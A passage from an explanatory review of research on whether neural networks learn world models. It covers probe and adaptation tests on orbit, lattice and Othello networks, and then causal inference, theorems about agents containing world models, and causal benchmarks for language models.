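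The researchers also conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample, but the five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The samples were random draws from one test set, and the same retrained network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits those predictions well, the search will probably return a different poor fit for each sample. The formulas could therefore differ even if the network didn't switch between laws, though the result does show that it didn't extrapolate by Newton's law.

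### A short line and an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on two simpler worlds, a lattice and Othello. In the lattice, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five places. For Othello, they used only openings made of the same ten moves in different orders, so that networks couldn't pass by recognising which moves a sequence contained.

Every network almost always predicted legal moves before the test. The table gives the rescaled scores for networks that started the test with random weights, followed by those for networks that had first learned to predict moves:

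| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

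On the lattice, the trained transformer did worst on both measures. The other four types carry a summary of the past from step to step, which suits a task where each move changes the walker's position by at most one. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about recurrent networks, and finds that transformers need much more data to learn to track a state over sequences of varying length.

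In Othello, learning to predict moves left the transformer's score for respecting boards unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing them. Increasing the size of the retraining datasets from 10 to 500 examples lowered the trained transformer's score for respecting boards from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for distinguishing them from 0.36 to 0.85. The extra examples apparently taught it to separate individual sequences, including some that led to the same board. The number of retraining steps affected the transformer's scores much less.

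### Boards with the same legal moves

The networks may have sorted inputs by something coarser than the full state. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and a network trained to predict the next move may not need to tell them apart at that point. Vafa and colleagues therefore scored how well the networks distinguished states with the same legal moves separately from states with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on Othello boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on boards with different ones. All five networks showed such a gap in both worlds. When the researchers retrained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed the right set of moves.

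Similarity between nearby places could account for part of the gap. The three middle places on the lattice all allow the same moves, but they are also close together, on average 1.3 steps apart. Pairs of places with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that treated nearby places alike would show the same pattern. Comparing pairs that are equally far apart would separate the two explanations.

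Grouping boards by their legal moves is also not enough to continue a game, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary Othello transformers with "myopic" ones, whose training does not reward computing something early for use in later predictions. Probes recovered much less of the board from the myopic networks. These networks also predicted moves less well, which confounds the comparison, but the result suggests that ordinary training favours keeping more of the board than predicting the next move requires.

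### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

If the probe measures something useful, networks with better scores should learn new tasks about the board more easily. Vafa and colleagues trained each network on three such tasks, for example to say whether black or white has more discs. They combined the two scores into one ratio:

respecting / (1 − distinguishing)

They report that the ratio correlates with accuracy on the three tasks at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. However, they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so a higher ratio went with worse accuracy.

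The RNN shows how this can happen. Before it learned Othello, its predictions were close to random, so it scored a nearly perfect 0.99 for distinguishing boards and had a ratio of about 23. After it learned Othello, its ratio fell to 3.1, but it did better on all three tasks. The score for respecting states is more promising on its own, since its correlations are in the right direction and range from 0.53 to 0.77.

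Training on Othello didn't improve the transformer's probe scores, but it did raise accuracy on the disc-counting task from 75% to 96%. The transformer had therefore learned something about the board that helped with a new task but didn't show up in the probe scores.

### A reply about coordinates and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. The first problem they identify is how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Each bin covers about 0.014 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun is one), so Earth's orbit is about 140 bins wide. Each token's vector is initially random, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring bins are no more similar than those for distant bins.

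Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. In these vectors, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them, unless it represents position accurately.

To find out what would improve the map, they trained small transformers on simple waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error in the map followed

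1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. Making the token vectors longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

The low R² is a plausible partial explanation. It describes only the vectors that enter the first layer, and the network predicted positions so accurately that its later layers must have represented location better than those vectors did.

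Liu and colleagues then dropped the bins and gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, probably because small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs. In Liu and colleagues' trials, these errors led the network to predict that planets would fall into the sun or fly off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With the best amount of noise, the network did better than the best version with bins at every training set size.

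These networks still didn't consistently represent forces more precisely than orbits. The researchers fitted linear probes for the force on the planet and for the dimensions and orientation of its elliptical orbit. Which of these the probes could read more precisely depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Positions the network could use | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse |
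|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted better, probably because using many points averages out errors.

### What the short window shows

With only two positions available, a network has little choice but to compute something like a force. If Δt is the time between positions, then for small steps

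next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The formula's first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which in these simulations is the same as the force. The formula can also be rearranged to recover the acceleration approximately by adding and subtracting the previous, current and next positions, which is the kind of calculation a linear probe does. The probe's success may therefore show little more than that the network predicts well, and the force comes close to failing Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that an emergent world model not be readable from the output.

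The simulations were also simpler than the original ones because every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the suns' masses varied tenfold. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction, but it takes at least three to give its acceleration, so a network limited to two couldn't tell a heavy sun from a light one.

Liu and colleagues show convincingly that the input format and window length change what probes can read. But they didn't edit the activations or repeat the adaptation test, so it is unknown whether their Newtonian network uses the force it encodes, or whether it would learn to predict forces from a few labels.

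The Keplerian network's task was to continue orbits, and it can do that correctly using an ellipse, without representing a force. In some cases the data can't identify the force. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes a planet on a circular orbit under two different laws. In one, the pull weakens with the square of the distance; in the other, it grows in proportion to distance. If the two pulls are equal at the orbit's radius, the motion is identical forever. Releasing the planet from rest at twice that radius would distinguish the laws, because the pull would be eight times as strong under the second law as under the first. The varied ellipses in the orbit experiments do rule out the second law, but a network can predict them all without representing either law.

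### Repeating the force test

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues ran a closer follow-up to the original force test. They trained several transformers on simulated orbits, still using 7,000 bins, and then retrained each on 25 force labels from each of 16 orbits. They measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and true forces.

The ordinary network's predictions had an average cosine of 0.34. The best of nine variants averaged 0.54, which still corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. That variant predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and had an extra training objective about how its representation changes over time. The comparison used only one training run of each variant. In a separate check on one orbit, always predicting the same average direction scored 0.39, slightly better than the networks did.

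The direction of the force is the easy part to learn, since it always points at the star. A network that can't learn this from 25 examples probably represents positions in a format that is hard to reuse. That result fits Liu and colleagues' diagnosis better than it fits the explanation that the network simply failed to discover gravity.

Training the network to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average forecasting error from 0.86 to 0.14 over five training runs. But after retraining on force labels, it predicted the direction of forces no better than the ordinary network did (0.29 for both).

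### Finding old structure or learning something new

The inductive bias probe retrains the network it measures, so a good result could come from structure the network already had or from structure it acquired during retraining. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in the simple networks it studies, retraining can add a feature that earlier training never involved. In these networks, the number of examples required doesn't depend on how many features the network already has.

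Fitting a linear probe without retraining the network excludes this possibility. Christou and colleagues fitted such probes for acceleration on four variants that predict relative movement, and the errors were about 99% as large as those from predicting no acceleration. Very little of whatever these networks learned about forces during full retraining was linearly readable beforehand.

A bad result is just as hard to interpret, because retraining may fail to use structure the network already has. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The questions identified the cities only by code names, but a network trained on all seven tasks developed a recognisable map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and retrained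 that network on one kind of question at a time.

After learning about the new cities through questions about angles, the network could also answer other kinds of question about them, but after learning through distances it could answer only questions about distance. When the retraining combined distance with another task, probes fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when it combined two tasks other than distance. A network that had the new cities in its training data from the start placed them normally, so their location didn't cause the errors. The same network can therefore pass or fail an adaptation test depending on the task used for retraining.

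Probes and edits have shown that Othello transformers represent the board and use it to choose moves, but their activations also contain other information, such as the latest move. Retraining on coin-toss labels may use any of this information. A low score for respecting boards therefore shows that retraining did not rely on the board alone, but the network may still represent the board accurately.

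How a network stores what it has learned can also affect how quickly it learns a related task. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) retrained networks on subtraction after they had learned addition. Networks that had concentrated the addition calculation in a few units needed 640 passes through the data, while those that had spread it widely needed 1,540, compared with 1,410 for a new network. An experimenter who tested only the networks with widely spread calculations might wrongly conclude that a network learns nothing from addition that could help with subtraction.

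Despite these complications, better representations can make later learning easier. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes, training some to predict the cube's state as well. The networks trained to predict the state represented the cube more accurately and gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. With a fixed amount of task-specific training, probe accuracy strongly predicted the gain. It is therefore best to probe a network before retraining to establish what it encodes, and to use an adaptation test to find out whether new learning builds on it.

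### Large pretrained models

Running the full test on a large model requires retraining it a hundred times, which is expensive, and outsiders can't retrain most leading models. Vafa and colleagues therefore put the examples in a prompt. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five simulated orbits. For each orbit, they gave the model 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the size of the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong.

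The task is easy for anyone who recognises the numbers as gravitational forces. The masses don't change within one orbit, so force times squared distance is constant, and one known force is enough to calculate the rest. But the prompt labelled the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned forces. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so they may have failed to apply it rather than lacked it. Labelling the numbers as forces would help distinguish these explanations.

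*InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) also relied on examples in the prompt, but its examples violated physical laws such as the conservation of momentum. It showed a few such collisions to models that can process images, then asked about new collisions of the same kind. The models were weak at inferring the altered rule, and weaker when the examples came without questions and answers. They also struggled to apply the ordinary laws, so reliance on what they had already learned can't fully explain their failure with altered ones. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

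## Telling causal structure from correlation

A network can predict new cases well and still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed a variable. Othello hardly tests for this, because each move comes before the change it causes and no hidden factor influences both. In much real data, two variables are correlated only because a third causes both.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

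The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first concerns observation. In the earlier rain example, someone who sees a wet street should expect umbrellas with probability 0.68.

The second level concerns intervention, which here means a change to a variable in the world rather than to a network's activations. If someone wets the street with a hose, the probability of umbrellas stays at 0.5:

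P(umbrellas | do(street wet)) = 0.5

The "do" means someone set the variable from outside. Its usual causes no longer control it, so its factor drops out of the graph's formula. That leaves P(rain) × P(umbrellas | rain), so the wet street is no longer evidence of rain.

Counterfactual questions, the third level, concern what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Suppose a patient took a drug and recovered, and trials show that half of all patients recover with the drug and half without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case this patient would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the rest from recovering, in which case this patient would not have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, so even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered.

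### Simpson's paradox

Observation and intervention can give opposite answers. In this invented example, a treatment looks harmful overall but helps in both groups of patients, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox:

| Patients | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

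The treated patients did worse overall because doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases. If severity is the only common cause of treatment and recovery, we can correct for it by weighting the two groups by their share of all patients, which is half each:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Without treatment, the same calculation gives 0.55, so the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points.

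But the numbers alone don't justify this correction. Suppose doctors had assigned the treatment at random, and the two rows were patients with low and high blood pressure afterwards. The treatment would then have caused most of the high blood pressure, and correcting for blood pressure would hide part of the harm. The overall comparison would correctly show that the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points. A network could learn every number in the table and still be unable to determine which explanation was true.

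### Two graphs with the same data

Passive data can also leave the direction of a single arrow open. If it rains on half of all days and the street matches the weather 80% of the time, a graph in which rain wets the street fits the data exactly as well as one in which a wet street causes rain:

| Probability | Rain causes wet street | Wet street causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and a wet street together | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
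| Rain, if we see a wet street | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rain, if we wet the street | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wet street, if we make it rain | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The graphs differ only in the last two rows, which can't be filled in by passive observation. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions determine it, and here the causal direction isn't identifiable. Extra assumptions can help, such as that causes come before their effects. Some larger graphs can also be told apart using passive data, because two independent causes of one effect are uncorrelated, while two effects of one cause usually are correlated.

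Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data is limited to association, the first level of his causal hierarchy, whatever its training objective. This seems to include language models, which learn by predicting text.

### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that passive data are not always purely observational. For example, the results in a scientific paper come from experiments, even if the reader didn't run them. A network trained on such records could learn how to experiment and then use that method on a system it has never seen.

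To test this, they trained a transformer-based agent to imitate an expert in small worlds with five variables. In each world, the expert first set every variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the action that would raise a target variable the most. The causal graph changed from one world to the next, but during training, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E.

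The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's method more closely than any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training. It could not succeed in a new world by watching without intervening.

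This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can teach only correlations. However, the agent reused a method for finding causal structure and learned the structure of each new world from its own experiments. The results therefore don't show that a network's weights can store the right causal graph after purely observational training.

Language can also supply missing information. In another task, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose the uniquely shaped object when the unique colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object.

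Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked episodes in which experiments showed that a feature such as colour or shape was the relevant one. The model could then carry out the experiments and correctly identify a new relevant feature, such as texture, but only if the prompt included explanations or written reasoning. This task was easier than designing an experiment from scratch, because the model chose from a short list of actions and the researchers had selected prompts that worked well for the two familiar features.

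### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

Theorists have approached the problem from the other direction, by asking whether an agent could be highly capable without any causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that it could not, for one demanding kind of capability. Their theorem has three main premises:

- The agent makes a decision that doesn't alter its environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk.
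- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- When someone changes the environment and tells the agent how, the agent makes the best decision without retraining. It can do so for changes to any variable, and for random mixtures of changes.

It follows that, except in finely tuned environments, the agent's decisions are enough to work out the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its success.

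In a simplified version of the proof, which uses the rain example, an agent bets on whether the street will be wet without seeing the weather. With probability p, someone makes it rain, and otherwise someone keeps the street dry. If rain wets the street 80% of the time, the street is wet with probability 0.8p, so the agent should switch its bet from "dry" to "wet" when p passes 0.625. An observer who sees where the agent switches can calculate how often rain wets the street, since 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If wet streets caused rain instead, making it rain would leave the street wet only half the time, so the street would be wet with probability 0.5p and the agent would never have a reason to switch. The observer can therefore use the bets to work out both the direction and the strength of the causal link.

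Agents whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal still reveal an approximate causal model, though it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that such a model is enough to work out nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The theorem implies that if the training data don't identify the causal graph, no learning method can guarantee an agent that adapts this well. But it assumes an agent that can adapt to changes in every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and a language model that answers some causal questions correctly falls far short of that. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model.

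### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. They assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment, which has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and rules that don't change. The agent must handle goals made of up to n steps, with a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

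√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201.

This proof also relies on bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time. The robot uses its first action to bet that the door will open either at most k times in ten pushes or more than k times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. The better bet changes between k = 6 and k = 7, so a capable robot's choices show that the probability is about 0.7.

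Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only known to handle goals for the next step. They tested agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

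The recovered model predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which makes it causal in a limited sense. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that the model is enough to answer questions about interventions, if choosing an action counts as one, but that in general it isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions. It also doesn't determine how two variables within the same state affect each other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

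Later work relaxes the premises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Nayebi assumes good performance only on average, and proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different futures.

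Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that the original premise is too strong for real agents. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their procedure needs each transition's true probability as an input, so it can check an agent in a known environment but can't discover the rules of an unknown one.

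None of these theorems establishes how the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Because the theorems hold for any architecture, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy them. The theorems give a reason to look for causal structure in a very capable network, but finding out whether the network has a compact representation that it reuses still requires probes and edits.

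### Reading causal graphs from transformers

Some researchers claim to have found causal graphs inside transformers. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) bases this claim on the attention patterns that emerge during training. Mohammadpour and Franke criticise this and other experiments because useful attention matched the true graph by design. Their objection seems right. The result shows that training can find the position that matters for a prediction, which is not trivial, but the data contained no misleading correlation between positions, so the experiment did not test whether the network could reject one.

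Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, don't rely on attention. They train a transformer to predict the next values of several variables over time, and then measure how sensitive each prediction is to each past value. Their theorem states that variable j directly influences variable i after a delay of ℓ steps exactly when

average of [∂ log p(current value of i | past) / ∂(value of j, ℓ steps earlier)]² > 0

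The theorem's four main assumptions are that no hidden variable creates a false link, that no variable affects another within the same time step, that the network's input goes far enough back in time, and that causal effects do not cancel out exactly.

In simulations, the method recovered the true causal arrows at least as well as established methods overall, and its advantage was clearest with many variables, long delays or nonlinear effects. Attention was a fairly good guide to the graph in one-layer transformers but revealed little about it in deeper ones, which is another reason to doubt claims based on attention alone.

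The word "inherently" in the title overstates the result, however. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any model that fits the probabilities would work. The direction of each arrow comes from the order of events, and the assumptions justify treating a useful predictor as a cause. Suppose rain wets the street at once and umbrellas appear a minute later, but the data don't include rain. The wet street then helps predict umbrellas, so the method would draw an arrow from the street to the umbrellas. In the simulations, accuracy fell as the number of hidden variables increased. Applying a second method, designed for hidden causes, to the transformer's graph recovered much of the lost accuracy.

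### Causal questions for language models

Critics have called language models "causal parrots". As Lampinen and colleagues summarise the argument, a model learns correlations between causal facts and the sentences that describe them, and recites those sentences, so we should not expect its causal ability to generalise. Chinchilla's success with a feature that was never relevant in its prompt counts against the strongest version of this view. But recitation is still a plausible explanation when a model correctly answers a familiar question, such as whether smoking causes cancer.

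*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) summarises the early benchmarks. CLadder (2023) covers all three of Pearl's levels, and models were less accurate on its formal questions. Corr2Cause (2024) tests whether models can infer what causes what from descriptions of correlations between variables, and models scored close to chance. In another 2023 study, GPT models did well on everyday causal questions. This is consistent with their relying on familiar facts, though formal questions may simply be harder. The models tested are now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

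*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) tests whether models can avoid common statistical errors when analysing data. In its five Simpson's paradox datasets, a drug seems to help overall but harms patients in every age group. It also includes Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases by a shared effect creates a false correlation. For example, if either of two unrelated illnesses can put someone in hospital, hospital patients without one are more likely to have the other.

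Including both paradoxes is a good idea, because a model that always splits the data into groups would handle the first and could be misled by the second. A stricter test would keep the numbers and change only the story, as with the two versions of the treatment table. A model that had memorised the textbook answer would get one version wrong.

### When observations override experiments

Xun also trained small transformers from scratch to find out what a network does when observational and experimental evidence conflict. In the 50 test worlds, raising a variable X always raised Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. The network saw a few records from a world and had to predict Y for several values of X that someone had set. A correct answer rose with X, a reversed one fell, and a flat one barely changed. Xun trained a separate network for each kind of evidence:

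| Records shown to the network | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

All three networks had trained only on questions about interventions. In a separate comparison, where all the records were observational, training with a larger share of intervention questions made the predicted effects larger but did not make their direction correct more often.

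The first row is the least surprising, since a few observations can't identify an effect when a common cause is hidden. The second row is more informative, because the experiments contained the evidence the network needed. Xun suggests following the correlation was a sensible strategy in training, where most pairs of variables had no hidden common cause.

Xun then varied the records shown to the second network without retraining it. With four experimental records and one observation, it was correct in 31 of 37 worlds, but with four observations it was correct in only 17. In a similar test, replacing the observations with zeros raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 25 out of 33. Xun concludes that the network could use experimental evidence but that the observations stopped it from doing so.

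That conclusion is doubtful, because every effect in the training worlds was positive. When Xun tested the networks on worlds adapted from CLadder, they usually predicted a positive effect even when the true effect was negative. Some of the correct answers in the main test may therefore have come from this default rather than from the experiments.

Xun retrained the networks on effects of both signs. The network given only experiments now recovered an average of 74% of the true effect in worlds like those in training, so a network can learn to infer an effect's direction from experimental records. The network that was also given observations recovered essentially none of the effect. This supports the claim that observations interfere with experimental evidence, but suggests that they can prevent a network from developing this ability as well as switch it off.

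Xun also copied activations from runs with zeros into runs with real observations. Doing this at the observation positions in the early layers removed nearly all of the interference. But an edit there is almost the same as replacing the observations themselves, so this result adds little to the earlier test.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to large language models. At 0.93 billion parameters, the network given both kinds of evidence still reversed more effects than the one given only experiments (14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50). But the experiments-only network was correct in just 14 worlds and flat in 33, so the larger networks had learned much less from experiments than the smaller ones had.
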